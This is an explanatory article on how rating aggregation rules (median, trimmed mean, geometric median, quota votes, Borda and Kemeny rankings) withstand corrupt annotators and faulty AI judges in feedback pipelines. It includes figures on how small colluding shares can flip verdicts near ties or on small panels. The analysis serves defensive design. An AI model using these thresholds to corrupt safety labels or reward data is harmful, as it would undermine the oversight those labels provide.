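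Hiring more annotators does not reduce the effect of corruption either if the corrupted share stays the same. Kamath divides the median's error into a sampling error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and a contamination error proportional to e. Going from 100 annotators to 10,000 divides the sampling error by ten and leaves the contamination error unchanged.

### What the honest annotators must be like

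All these figures depend on the normal curve. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (2025) compares the smallest errors that any estimate of the mean can guarantee under different assumptions about the honest data, however many scores are available. The last column omits constant factors, so only the rough proportions between its entries are meaningful:

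| Assumption about honest scores | Unavoidable error | Value at e = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | e | 0.01 |
| Extremes at least as rare as under a normal curve | e√log(1/e) | 0.02 |
| Finite variance only | √e | 0.1 |

If genuine annotators sometimes give extreme scores, the adversary's extreme scores are harder to dismiss. With 1% of scores corrupt, the unavoidable error under the weakest assumption is roughly ten times as large as it is if genuine scores follow a normal curve.

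The median is even less robust when annotators are polarised. If 52 annotators score an answer 2 and 48 score it 8, the median is 2. An adversary who changes three of the 2s to 8s moves the median to 8. The median's breakdown point is still one half, because breakdown requires an unbounded error and this error is only six points.

### Scales with a top and a bottom

Under a literal reading of the definition, even the average never breaks down on a scale from 0 to 10, because it cannot become infinite. Xuming He (2005), in another discussion of Davies and Gather's paper, shows that any estimate can be kept from becoming infinite by cutting it off at −n and n, where n is the number of scores. He considers this legitimate mathematics but contrary to the definition's purpose, which is to find the smallest corrupted share that makes an estimate totally uninformative or unusable. For a rule that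 sorts items into classes, he suggests that breakdown could mean performing no better than a random guess.

For ratings, one option is to say that a rule breaks down when the adversary can push its result to the end of the scale, which is close to a definition Oja discusses. Another is to fix the largest acceptable error in advance. Davies and Gather object that replacing infinity with some large number would make the definition less simple, but a platform with a pass mark already has a natural number to use. In the approval example, the largest acceptable error is one point. The average exceeds it at 25% corruption and the median at about 33%. At 45%, however, the average is 7.8 and the median 8.0, so the average does slightly better even though its breakdown point on an unlimited scale is zero and the median's is one half.

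*ROPOLL* says that averaging has "unbounded bias" even though its scores lie between 0 and a fixed maximum. The bias can be unbounded only because a faulty judge may emit a number outside the scale. If software rejected such numbers, a judge that gave every answer the top score could move the average of a three-judge panel by at most a third of the scale. The experiments are consistent with this explanation. The geometric median beat averaging by orders of magnitude when corrupt scores could be far out of range, but by only about 19% in attacks that imitated judges who confuse one quality of an answer with another.

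### Where one third comes from

A tolerance of one third often comes from research on computer systems that have no trusted party to do the counting. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals camped around a city who communicate only by messenger. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, but some of the generals, perhaps including the commander, are traitors. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

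With three generals, a single traitor makes this impossible. Consider what Lieutenant 1 hears in two cases:

| Traitor | The commander tells Lieutenant 1 | Lieutenant 2 tells Lieutenant 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 2, who lies about his order | "attack" | "he said retreat" |
| The commander, who sent conflicting orders | "attack" | "he said retreat" |

In the first case, Lieutenant 1 must attack because the loyal commander ordered it. He hears the same messages in the second case, so he attacks there too. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat whenever the commander tells him to, whatever Lieutenant 1 reports. So in the second case, one loyal lieutenant attacks while the other retreats. This is another exchange argument, but here the identical data are the messages one participant hears.

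The result extends to larger groups because each of the three generals can simulate up to m generals. A method that let 3m generals withstand m traitors would therefore also let three withstand one, so at least 3m + 1 generals are needed, which keeps the corrupted share below one third. Four generals can withstand one traitor if each lieutenant passes on the order he received and follows the majority of the three versions he then has. If one lieutenant lies, the two loyal ones each still have two correct versions. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants have the same three versions and reach the same result. Lamport and colleagues show that the limit is the same even if the generals only have to attack within ten minutes of one another.

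With unforgeable signatures, Lieutenant 2 can no longer invent an order to retreat, and if the commander signs two conflicting orders, the lieutenants can compare them and see that he is the traitor. Lamport and colleagues state that loyal generals can then agree on an order however many traitors there are. A majority vote among the generals would still need more honest votes than corrupt ones, which means at least 2n + 1 participants for n traitors. Lamport's note on *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) gives the same number for computers that use digital signatures.

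A trusted tally also changes the share of faulty participants a system can tolerate. In slides for a lecture at the Collège de France, Lamport describes an aircraft with three flight computers. Each controls a motor, and any two motors can overpower the third. If one computer signals "dive" and the others signal "climb", the aircraft climbs, even though exactly a third of the computers are faulty. An annotation platform that counts centrally is similar because each annotator sends one label to one server and cannot show different labels to different counters. The one-third limit could apply again if several organisations kept separate tallies, received unsigned labels directly from annotators, and then had to agree on each annotator's label.

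A guarantee of agreement is also weaker than a guarantee of a correct verdict. Lamport and colleagues do not try to define a bad plan, but remark that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither decision could be called bad. That is reasonable if the goal is to follow the honest generals' preference, but if annotators are judging whether a dose is poisonous, one of the two answers is wrong however evenly the honest annotators split.

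Some thresholds of one third are unrelated to Byzantine agreement. When annotators score several qualities at once, Tukey's median picks the point deepest in the cloud of scores. If the honest scores are normally distributed and a fraction e of all scores is corrupted, Adrover and Ruiz give the median's worst-case error as the m for which Φ(m) = (1 + e)/(2(1 − e)). At e = 1/3 the right-hand side reaches 1 and the error becomes infinite. *ROPOLL* gives the same estimate a breakdown point of 1/2, which contradicts both this formula and the value of 1/3 in *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017).

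A threshold of 1/3 can also be the limit of the range over which someone has proved a theorem. Kamath states his error bound for the ordinary median only for e below 1/3, although the median's breakdown point is 1/2. He gives less attention to exact constants, so his bound does not imply that the median fails at 1/3.

### Common thresholds and their four answers

| Threshold | Share of what | What the adversary may do | Assumption about the honest | Promise |
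|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote with a trusted tally: below 1/2 | votes on one question | see the honest votes and collude | all give the right answer | the right answer |
| Breakdown point of the median: 1/2 | scores | replace any scores | none | a finite error below the threshold |
| Median at 30% corruption | scores | add extreme scores | normal curve, very large crowd | an error of at most 0.57 standard deviations |
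| Kamath's bound for the median: below 1/3 | scores | see all the scores, then replace some | independent scores on a normal curve with known spread | with 95% probability, an error of order 1/√n + e |
| Breakdown point of Tukey's median: 1/3 | sets of scores for several qualities | add extreme sets of scores | normal distribution | a finite error below the threshold |
| Agreement without signatures: below 1/3 | participants | tell different participants different things | follow the agreed procedure | all honest participants accept the same message |
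| Agreement with signatures: any share | participants | lie, but not forge signatures | follow the agreed procedure | all honest participants accept the same message |

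## Choosing a rule: how much corruption each one tolerates

Annotators may give scores, yes-or-no verdicts or rankings, and each kind of judgement has its own set of rules. A rule that tolerates more corruption usually has drawbacks when everyone is honest, such as lower precision, longer computing time or more harmless answers blocked by mistake.

### Mean, trimmed mean and median

On an unlimited scale, the mean tolerates no corruption, because an annotator can move the mean of n scores by 5 points by changing one score by 5n. On a scale from 0 to 10, one of 100 annotators can move it by at most 0.1.

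Acharya and colleagues show that if a fraction a of the scores comes from a faulty source with average μ, and the true score is y, the mean is off by a(μ − y) on average, however many judges there are. For example, some software records an AI judge's unreadable output as zero. If that happens 20% of the time and the true score is 4, the panel's mean will be 3.2 on average.

The trimmed mean drops the k lowest and k highest scores and averages the rest. If at most k annotators are corrupt, the result stays within the range of the honest scores. This is because any score that survives the trimming is at least as high as the k scores dropped from the bottom. Of these k + 1 scores, including the survivor, at most k are corrupt, so at least one is honest, and the survivor is no lower than the lowest honest score. The same argument works at the top. But if k + 1 corrupt annotators all give the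 same huge score, one of their scores survives and can move the average arbitrarily far.

Suppose eight honest annotators give 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 and 6, with a mean of 4.75, and two corrupt annotators join them:

| Rule | Both corrupt annotators give 10 | Both give 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.8 | 203.8 |
| Trimmed mean, one score dropped from each end | 5.6 | 129.4 |
| Trimmed mean, two dropped from each end | 5.2 | 5.2 |
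| Median | 5 | 5 |

Choosing k is difficult. If k is too small, corrupt scores remain, and if it is too large, the rule discards honest scores and becomes less precise. Acharya and colleagues decided against the trimmed mean for their main method because choosing k well requires knowing how many judges are corrupt.

The median takes trimming to its limit and keeps only the middle score or two, so nobody has to choose k. But it is less precise than the mean when honest scores follow a normal distribution. If their standard deviation is σ, the mean of n scores has variance σ²/n, while the median's variance is about πσ²/(2n) for large n. Since π/2 is about 1.57, the median needs about 157 honest annotators to match the precision of a mean of 100.

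For yes-or-no reports, trimming is provably the best choice under certain conditions. Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, consider n experts, of whom k are adversaries who know the truth and see all the honest reports. The honest experts are equally accurate, but their errors may be correlated. The rule outputs a probability that the answer is yes. Guo and Kong measure its regret, which is its expected error minus that of an ideal observer who has only the honest reports and knows how they are correlated.

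If the error is the absolute gap between the stated probability and the truth, dropping the k lowest and k highest reports and averaging the rest gives the smallest worst-case regret. This holds as long as the adversaries' share stays below a limit that depends on how informative the experts' reports are. With ten experts, two adversaries among them, and seven reports of yes, dropping two reports from each end leaves five yeses and one no, which average to a probability of 83%. If the output must be yes or no, the best method is to pick one of the six remaining reports at random.

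Adversaries who make up a share g of the experts add regret of order g/(1 − 2g). This expression is 0.125 when g is 10% and 0.75 when g is 30%. Hiring more experts doesn't reduce it if g stays the same.

### The geometric median

When annotators score several qualities, a designer could take a separate median for each quality, but the combined result can resemble no annotator's view. If three annotators score helpfulness, honesty and clarity as (10, 0, 0), (0, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 10), all three medians are 0, although every annotator gave one quality a 10.

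The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the annotators' scores, gives each quality 3.3 in this example. To find it, software starts from the mean, weights each annotator's scores by the inverse of their distance from the current estimate, takes the weighted average, and repeats until the estimate barely changes. Acharya and colleagues say this takes microseconds for a typical panel of AI judges. The qualities need comparable scales first, because a quality scored from 0 to 100 would affect the distances far more than one scored from 0 to 4.

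Distant points have limited influence on the geometric median. Unless the geometric median coincides with one of the annotators' points, arrows of length 1 drawn from it towards each point must cancel out, because otherwise a small move would shorten the total distance. A corrupt annotator contributes one arrow of length 1, however distant their point is. If the estimate were extremely far from the honest points, the honest arrows would all point in nearly the same direction, and a corrupt minority could not cancel them. The mean balances arrows of full length, so a more distant point has more influence on it.

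Acharya and colleagues turn this into a bound by using a result that Stanislav Minsker published in 2015. If all but a share a of the points lie within distance r of the true scores, the geometric median lies within C × r of them, where

C = (1 − a)/√(1 − 2a).

| Share of points farther than r from the truth | C |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.01 |
| One of three | 1.15 |
| 40% | 1.34 |
| 45% | 1.74 |
| 49% | 3.61 |

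C grows without limit as the share approaches one half. Honest annotators whose scores are far from the truth count towards that share too, so if there are any, the corrupted share has to stay lower.

### Tests on AI judges and attack detectors

Acharya and colleagues tested these rules on 13 openly available AI judges, with between 4 billion and 675 billion parameters. The judges scored AI-written answers from three datasets: HelpSteer 2, HelpSteer 3 and UltraFeedback. Trained people had supplied the reference scores for HelpSteer 2, and the AI model GPT-4 those for UltraFeedback. In the main tests, panels of three judges scored each answer, and the researchers replaced each judge's scores with corrupt ones at rates from 0% to 50%. They reported the root mean square error, which measures the typical distance from the reference scores:

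| Replacement scores | Error of the mean and the geometric median |
|---|---|
| Far outside the scale, at 40% (HelpSteer 2) | mean about 4,951, geometric median about 9.2 |
| Each quality set at random to the top or bottom of the scale, at 30% (HelpSteer 2) | mean about 1.45, geometric median 1.18 |
| All zeros, or the true scores reversed | within 0.3 of each other |
| True scores plus moderate random noise | mean slightly better |
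| None | geometric median worse by up to 6.4%, typically by 0.9% |

The first result is less impressive than it looks. An error of 9.2 is more than twice the length of HelpSteer 2's 0-to-4 scale. At a corruption rate of 40%, two or more of the three judges are corrupt in 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ ≈ 35% of cases, and the geometric median offers no guarantee in those cases.

The noise test was a control to check whether the geometric median helps with imprecise judges as well as biased ones. It didn't help with imprecise judges, and the mean did slightly better, as expected from statistical theory when errors are normal and centred on the truth. All the rules became more accurate as the researchers replaced more scores, which suggests that the noisy replacements were closer to the reference scores than the judges' own scores were.

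The corruption in these tests was artificial and mostly far more frequent than the failures the researchers observed. On average, judges returned unreadable output 0.6% of the time on HelpSteer 2 and 3.4% on HelpSteer 3, although the smallest judge did so 33% of the time on HelpSteer 3. These figures exclude readable but biased scores, so the true failure rate could be higher. Acharya and colleagues say the most important next step is a large test on naturally occurring failures. Until someone runs one, the main argument for the geometric median is that it does little harm when the judges are sound.

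Wang (2026), in *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated*, tested the trimmed mean and the median on ten AI agents that estimated the probability that network traffic was an attack. Wang turned up to six of them into adversaries, who either always reported 1% or reversed the true label. The table gives the percentage of attacks that each rule missed:

| Adversaries out of ten | Always report 1%: trimmed mean | Always report 1%: median | Reverse the label: trimmed mean | Reverse the label: median |
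|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 21.6 | 26.8 | 46.6 | 49.0 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 97.3 | 97.3 |

Both rules work well with four adversaries and fail with six. Wang set the trimmed mean to 20%, which usually means dropping two of ten reports from each end. On that reading, the rule worked with twice as many adversaries as the trimming argument covers, because probabilities are bounded and the remaining corrupt reports can move the average only so far. If six honest agents report 99% and four adversaries report 1%, trimming leaves four honest and two corrupt reports. Their average is 66%, above the one-half threshold for an alarm. With five adversaries, three reports of each kind remain and the average is exactly 50%.

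Wang favours another rule, which missed only 1.7% of attacks when six agents reversed the label. It weights each agent by how much that agent improves accuracy on cases with known outcomes. These outcomes are outside information, so the result does not contradict the limit on rules that use only the crowd's answers. The rule still missed every attack when six agents always reported 1%.

### Quota rules for yes-or-no verdicts

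A quota rule approves an answer if at least a fraction q of annotators mark it safe. The earlier rule, under which 30 of 100 annotators could block an answer, is an example. Let c be the fraction of annotators who are corrupted, and suppose every honest annotator correctly judges whether an answer is dangerous.

- If the answer is dangerous, only the corrupt annotators mark it safe. The adversary gets it approved if c ≥ q.
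- If the answer is harmless, only the honest annotators mark it safe. The adversary blocks it if 1 − c < q, which means c > 1 − q.

The two thresholds, q and 1 − q, add up to 1, so a designer who wants the smaller one to be as large as possible should choose q = 1/2.

The table compares majority vote with an 80% quota for a panel of 100. In the lower two rows, honest annotators make the wrong judgement 10% of the time, and the figures use the average number of mistakes:

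| Corrupt annotators needed to | Majority (51 approvals) | 80% quota (80 approvals) |
|---|---|---|
| approve a dangerous answer, honest annotators unanimous | 51 | 80 |
| block a harmless answer, honest annotators unanimous | 50 | 21 |
| approve a dangerous answer, 10% honest error | 46 | 78 |
| block a harmless answer, 10% honest error | 44 | 12 |

Mistakes by honest annotators nearly halve the number of corrupt annotators needed to block a harmless answer under the 80% quota. If honest annotators wrongly marked 20% of harmless answers unsafe, a typical harmless answer would get exactly 80 approvals, so one corrupt annotator could block it.

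A high quota blocks more harmless answers than majority vote does even when no annotator is corrupt, especially on small panels. Suppose five annotators each make the right judgement 90% of the time, independently. Majority vote blocks 0.9% of harmless answers and approves 0.9% of dangerous ones. Requiring four approvals out of five blocks 8.1% of harmless answers and approves 0.05% of dangerous ones.

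The best quota depends on the relative cost of the two errors and on how likely the adversary is to control a large share. For example, suppose the chance of controlling at least a share x halves with every ten percentage points, so that it equals 2^(−10x). Let a wrongly approved answer cost K times as much as a wrongly blocked one. If dangerous and harmless answers are equally common and the adversary attacks whenever it can, the expected loss is proportional to

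K × 2^(−10q) + 2^(−10(1 − q)).

The sum is smallest when its two terms are equal, which gives q = 1/2 + log₂(K)/20. If the two errors are equally bad, K is 1 and the best quota is one half. An 80% quota is best when a false approval is 64 times as bad as a false block. If harmless answers are 19 times as common as dangerous ones, a false approval has to be 19 × 64, or 1,216, times as bad for 80% to be the best quota.

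### Borda, Copeland and Kemeny

Annotators may instead rank several options, such as different chatbot answers to the same question. Le Caillec, van Elst and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip*, describe three common ways to combine rankings:

- Borda's rule orders the options by their average rank. With m options, this is the same as giving m − 1 points for first place, m − 2 for second, and so on down to 0.
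- Copeland's rule holds a majority vote between every two options and orders them by wins minus losses.
- Kemeny's rule chooses the ranking with the fewest disagreements with the annotators' rankings, counting one disagreement each time an annotator puts a pair in the opposite order.

Borda's rule, to which standard reward models are closely related, is the easiest of the three to manipulate when honest annotators agree. Suppose they all rank A first and B second, and a corrupted share c of annotators rank B first and A last. The average scores are then

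A: (1 − c)(m − 1)

B: (1 − c)(m − 2) + c(m − 1).

B overtakes A when c(m − 1) > 1 − c, which simplifies to c > 1/m. No attack works with a smaller share, because each honest annotator puts A at least one point ahead of every other option, and each corrupt annotator can put another option at most m − 1 points ahead of A.

With ten options and 100 annotators, 11 corrupt annotators are enough to put B ahead of A. A gets 89 × 9 = 801 points, while B gets 89 × 8 + 11 × 9 = 811.

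| Number of options | Corrupted share above which B can win |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 33.3% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 20 | 5% |

An adversary who can add options to the list can therefore weaken Borda's rule without recruiting more annotators. Making a poor option win takes a larger share of annotators. For the option that honest annotators rank kth to win, the adversary must control a share above (k − 1)/(m + k − 2), where m is the number of options. With ten options, that is 31% for the fifth-ranked option and 50% for the last.

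Copeland's and Kemeny's rules resist this attack because they depend on pairwise majorities. In the example with 11 corrupt annotators, A still beats every other option by 89 to 11. If honest annotators all submit the same ranking, both rules return that ranking as long as fewer than half of all annotators are corrupt.

Le Caillec and colleagues note that all three rules give the same ranking if the pairwise votes are consistent enough. One requirement is that when majorities prefer A to B and B to C, the share preferring A to C must be at least as large as each of the other two shares. The attack on Borda violates this, because 89% of annotators prefer A to B and 100% prefer B to C, but only 89% prefer A to C.

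Le Caillec and colleagues also ran Borda's and Copeland's rules on contaminated ranking data and report that both were robust. This is compatible with the 1/m result, which describes the worst case, because an experiment covers only the datasets and attacks the researchers chose.

### Why near-ties make Kemeny's ranking fragile

Honest annotators rarely submit identical rankings, and Kemeny's tolerance can fall from almost one half to a few per cent when they are closely divided. Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis*, measure this with a breakdown function. The usual breakdown point is of little use for rankings, because two rankings cannot be arbitrarily far apart. The breakdown function instead gives the corruption needed for each amount of damage:

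ε*(δ) = the smallest share of rankings that an adversary must replace to reverse at least a fraction δ of the pairs in the result.

Three sets of 100 honest rankings of four options show how much this share can vary:

| Honest rankings | Replacements needed under Kemeny's rule |
|---|---|
| 100 rank A, B, C, D | 51 to reverse any pair |
| 51 rank A, B, C, D and 49 rank B, A, C, D | 2 to reverse A and B, 51 to reverse any other pair |
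| 52 rank A, B, C, D and 48 rank D, C, B, A | 3 to reverse all six pairs |

In the last row, every pair is split 52 to 48. Replacing three of the 52 rankings with D, C, B, A changes every split to 49 to 51, so 3% corruption reverses the whole result.

The size of each majority explains the difference. *Statistical Depth Functions for Ranking Distributions* (Goibert, Clémençon and colleagues, 2022) shows that if the pairwise majorities contain no cycles, reversing a pair adds 2|p − 1/2| disagreements per annotator, where p is the share who prefer one option to the other. With 100 annotators, reversing a 90–10 pair adds 80 disagreements, but reversing a 51–49 pair adds only two, so the adversary has little to overcome when options are nearly tied.

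In a four-option example from the 2023 paper, changing less than 5% of the distribution of rankings reverses the order of more than half of the pairs. Goibert and colleagues connect this weakness to fake reviews on recommendation sites, where a seller can cheaply move a product above close competitors.

They also find that no single measure of distance between rankings gives the most robust result in every case, so Kemeny's rule is not always safer than Borda's. Suppose 51 annotators rank A, B, C, D and 49 rank B, C, D, A. Kemeny's rule puts A first, but replacing two rankings can move A to last place. Borda's rule puts B first, with 249 points to A's 153. Each replacement can reduce that lead by at most six points, so the adversary needs 17 replacements to make A the winner.

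As a remedy, Goibert and colleagues allow ties in the result. Their method starts from Kemeny's ranking and merges neighbouring options whose pairwise votes are close to 50–50. In their tests with four options, this made nearly tied rankings much harder to attack, and the result represented the annotators almost as well.

The designer still has to decide how close two options must be to count as tied. In one example, 52% of annotators prefer B to C and 51% prefer C to D, but 70% prefer B to D. A strict threshold allows a tie between B and C or between C and D, but not among all three. A threshold loose enough to tie every option would make the result impossible to attack but also useless.

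### Tolerance and cost compared

The tolerances below are shares of annotators, each submitting one judgement. For verdicts and rankings, they assume that honest annotators agree.

| Rule | Tolerance | Cost when nobody is corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | none on an unlimited scale | none if errors are normal and centred on the truth |
| Trimmed mean | k of n annotators, if the rule drops k scores from each end | some loss of precision, and the designer must choose k |
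| Median | below 1/2 | about 57% more annotators for the same precision, if scores are normal |
| Geometric median | below 1/2, or one judge on a panel of three | up to 6.4% more error in tests on AI judges |
| Majority vote | below 1/2 for both errors | no extra protection against the costlier error |
| 80% quota | below 80% for false approvals, up to 20% for false blocks | 8.1% of harmless answers blocked on a panel of five with 10% individual error, against 0.9% under majority vote |
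| Borda | up to 1/m with m options | little computation, but the winner can differ from an option that beats every other by majority |
| Copeland | below 1/2, but far lower near ties | ignores the size of each majority and can leave options tied |
| Kemeny | below 1/2, but far lower near ties | computation can become impractical with many options |

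## When a minority is enough: close votes and small panels

Near-ties weaken simple majority vote just as they weaken Kemeny's ranking. An adversary needs half the crowd only when the honest annotators are unanimous. If they are split, the corrupt annotators can add their votes to those of the honest annotators who already favour the wrong answer.

### The honest margin

Let c be the corrupted share of annotators and h the fraction of honest annotators who favour the right answer. The honest margin is how far they lean towards that answer. If every corrupt annotator votes for the wrong answer, the shares of the total vote are

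right: (1 − c)h

wrong: (1 − c)(1 − h) + c.

The wrong answer wins when the second share is larger. Subtracting (1 − c)(1 − h) from both gives c > (1 − c)(2h − 1), which rearranges to

c > (2h − 1)/(2h).

| Honest annotators who favour the right answer | Corrupted share above which the wrong answer wins | Same, if the adversary bribes only people who would have voted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
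| 90% | 44.4% | 40% |
| 60% | 16.7% | 10% |
| 55% | 9.1% | 5% |

The middle column applies when the adversary brings in its own accounts or bribes people without knowing how they would have voted. The last column applies when the adversary replaces honest votes instead of adding its own, as in the earlier 60–40 example. The adversary then needs only a share of h − 1/2, where h is measured over the whole crowd before the bribery.

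A few honest dissenters lower the threshold only a little, but it falls quickly as the honest vote gets close. Near an even split, the threshold roughly equals the honest lead. If honest annotators split 55–45, their lead is ten percentage points, and a corrupted share of 9.1% cancels it.

A single tolerance figure for a whole dataset can therefore mislead. Suppose large crowds judge 1,000 chatbot answers, and 95% of honest annotators choose the right verdict on 800 of them but only 55% do on the other 200. An adversary who controls 15% of the annotators can reverse all of the 200 verdicts but none of the 800, where the threshold is 47.4%.

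### The square-root threshold

The formula treats h as exact, but honest votes also vary by chance, which matters when the honest annotators are almost evenly divided. If 10,000 honest annotators each choose between two answers as if by tossing a fair coin, the lead of one answer over the other averages zero, with a standard deviation of √10,000 = 100 votes. A group of 200 colluders, about 2% of the total, can choose the winner whenever the honest lead is below 200 votes, or two standard deviations, which happens about 95% of the time.

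| Colluders alongside 10,000 coin-tossers | Share of all annotators | How often they can choose the result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 8% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 38% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 68% |
| 200 | 2.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 2.9% | 99.7% |

If honest votes are coin tosses, the number of colluders needed to control the result grows with the square root of the crowd's size, so the share needed shrinks as the crowd grows. The square root is 10% of a crowd of 100, but only 0.1% of a crowd of a million.

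Researchers have proved versions of this result for elections with several options, under restrictive assumptions about the honest votes. Procaccia and Rosenschein (2007), in *Average-Case Tractability of Manipulation in Voting via the Fraction of Manipulators*, study rules that award points by rank, such as the Borda count. They show that a coalition much smaller than the square root of the number of honest voters almost never affects the outcome, provided that honest voters vote independently and each vote contains a minimum amount of randomness. The voters can have different leanings.

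For larger coalitions, Procaccia and Rosenschein also assume that all honest votes follow the same distribution. If two or more options tie for the highest expected score, a coalition much larger than the square root of the crowd's size can almost always choose which of them wins. If a single option has the highest expected score, the coalition almost always fails as long as its share of the crowd shrinks towards zero as the crowd grows, so exceeding the square root is enough for control only in near-ties.

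Xia and Conitzer (2008), in *Generalized scoring rules and the frequency of coalitional manipulability*, extend the analysis to a class that includes almost every common voting rule. Under conditions on how the votes arise, a coalition of order nᵖ among n voters, with p below 1/2, can manipulate the result with probability of order nᵖ⁻¹ᐟ². With n = 10,000 and p = 1/4, about ten colluders would have a chance of order one in ten. This estimate omits the constant factor, but it is close to the 8% in the table.

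Neither paper settles what happens when the coalition's size is close to the square root of the number of voters. Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2012), in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, prove that the chance of success in this range rises smoothly as the coalition grows. They assume that votes are independent and follow one distribution, that every ranking has at least some fixed probability, and that every option keeps a real chance of winning however many voters there are. The last condition excludes clear favourites. They note that if an option's chance of winning vanishes as the number of voters grows, a coalition has to be a fixed share of the voters to elect it.

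Their theorem can greatly overstate how many colluders are needed. It guarantees success to a coalition of c√n voters and gives a formula for c. For two answers, fair-coin votes and 95% certainty, the formula gives c ≈ 115, or about 11,500 colluders in a crowd of 10,000. A normal approximation shows that about 200 are enough. *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (Walsh, 2010) reports experiments with single transferable vote, a rule that repeatedly eliminates the weakest option. In those experiments, a coalition of about √n voters could make a randomly chosen candidate win roughly half the time.

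Xia (2022) shows in *The Impact of a Coalition* that, for many common rules, the chance that some coalition of B of the n voters can influence the result is proportional to B/√n, up to a ceiling. Making the last-placed option win is harder. With three options and a rule such as Borda's, the chance is proportional to the square of B/√n, so ten colluders among 10,000 voters have a chance on the order of 1% instead of 10%. Xia acknowledges that the usual model of honest votes, in which every ranking is equally likely, is widely criticized as unrealistic.

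Even a slight honest lean makes a large difference. Here 200 colluders back the wrong answer against 10,000 honest annotators:

| Honest annotators' chance of voting correctly | Wrong answer wins without colluders | Wrong answer wins with 200 colluders |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 98% |
| 50.5% | 16% | 84% |
| 51% | 2.3% | 50% |
| 52% | below 0.01% | 2.3% |
| 55% | practically never | practically never |

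At 51%, the honest-margin formula gives a threshold of 0.02/1.02, which is exactly 200 out of 10,200, or about 1.96%. This is the point where the adversary has an even chance, and the square root gives the width of the uncertain zone around it.

Honest opinion also leans by different amounts on a platform's many items. If h is equally likely to be anywhere between 40% and 60%, the honest lead on an item can reach about 2,000 votes in either direction. The 200 colluders then decide about 10% of the items, compared with 95% if every honest vote is a coin toss. Their influence depends mostly on how many items are close.

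### Small panels drawn from a large pool

With the usual three to five labels per item, a panel can have a corrupt majority even when the pool does not. Suppose the platform draws each panel at random from a large pool in which a share p of annotators is corrupt, and honest annotators are unanimous. With five annotators, the adversary needs at least three seats, and the probability of getting them is

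10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

For p = 10%, the three terms are 0.81%, 0.045% and 0.001%, which add up to about 0.9%. The same calculation for other panel sizes gives the share of items on which the adversary has a majority:

| Corrupted share of the pool | 3 annotators | 5 annotators | 11 annotators | 101 annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.03% | practically none |
| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 1.2% | practically none |
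| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 24.7% | 2.1% |

The adversary's share is below the one-half limit in all three pools. Yet in a project with 10,000 items and five labels each, an adversary with 20% of the pool controls the verdict on about 580 items.

Honest mistakes add to the damage. If each honest annotator is right 90% of the time, corrupting 10% of the pool raises a five-person panel's error rate from 0.9% to 5.1%, and corrupting 20% raises it to 13.8%.

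Larger panels help only if the corrupted share of the pool is below the honest-margin threshold. If honest annotators are right 55% of the time on a question, that threshold is 9.1%. If 10% of the pool is corrupt, each seat produces a correct vote with probability 0.9 × 0.55 = 49.5%. A panel of five is then wrong 51% of the time, a panel of 1,001 62% of the time, and a panel of 10,001 84% of the time. In this case, a platform that responds to close votes by collecting more labels would make its verdicts worse.

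### Random assignment and self-selection

Random assignment prevents an adversary from choosing which items it labels. Suppose it wants to control the verdicts on 30 particular items, such as all those that mention one company. If it controls 10% of the pool and each item goes to a random panel of five, it has a 23% chance of getting a majority on at least one of the 30 items and practically no chance of getting a majority on all of them.

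If annotators choose their own items, 90 labels are enough, or 0.18% of a project with 50,000. An adversary that simply wants to control as many items as possible would put exactly three labels on each and waste none:

| Corrupted share of labels | Items with a corrupt majority, random panels of five | Items with a corrupt majority, self-selected items |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 16.7% |
| 20% | 5.8% | 33.3% |
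| 40% | 31.7% | 66.7% |

The last column is 5/3 of the corrupted share. It assumes honest annotators all agree. If they don't, and the platform shows the running count, colluders can do better by waiting for close items. When the first three honest labels split two to one for the right answer, two corrupt labels reverse the result.

A platform can unknowingly lose the benefit of random assignment by letting annotators skip items. If it gives a random item to whoever asks for work, a colluder can keep skipping items until they get one they want to target. Drawing a new annotator at random for each vacant seat avoids this, because a colluder who declines an item loses the seat to another annotator.

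The relevant pool may also be much smaller than the whole workforce. Suppose only 20 of 1,000 annotators can read a language, and 10 of those 20 are corrupt. If everyone else is honest, only 1% of the workforce is corrupt, but a random five-person panel for that language has a 50% chance of having a corrupt majority.

### How close honest harm labels are

Annotators often divide closely over whether something is harmful, to judge from two studies published in 2026. Neither involved an adversary.

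*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that annotators often answer without holding a stable opinion. One of its two datasets comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the same 150 requests to an AI system from 0 (harmless) to 100 (most harmful).

Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm. They divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings, and split the annotators at the median of this ratio. They then simulated panels of five, counting a request as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Panels drawn from the more consistent half reached a different majority verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 requests, and panels drawn from the less consistent half did so on 11.

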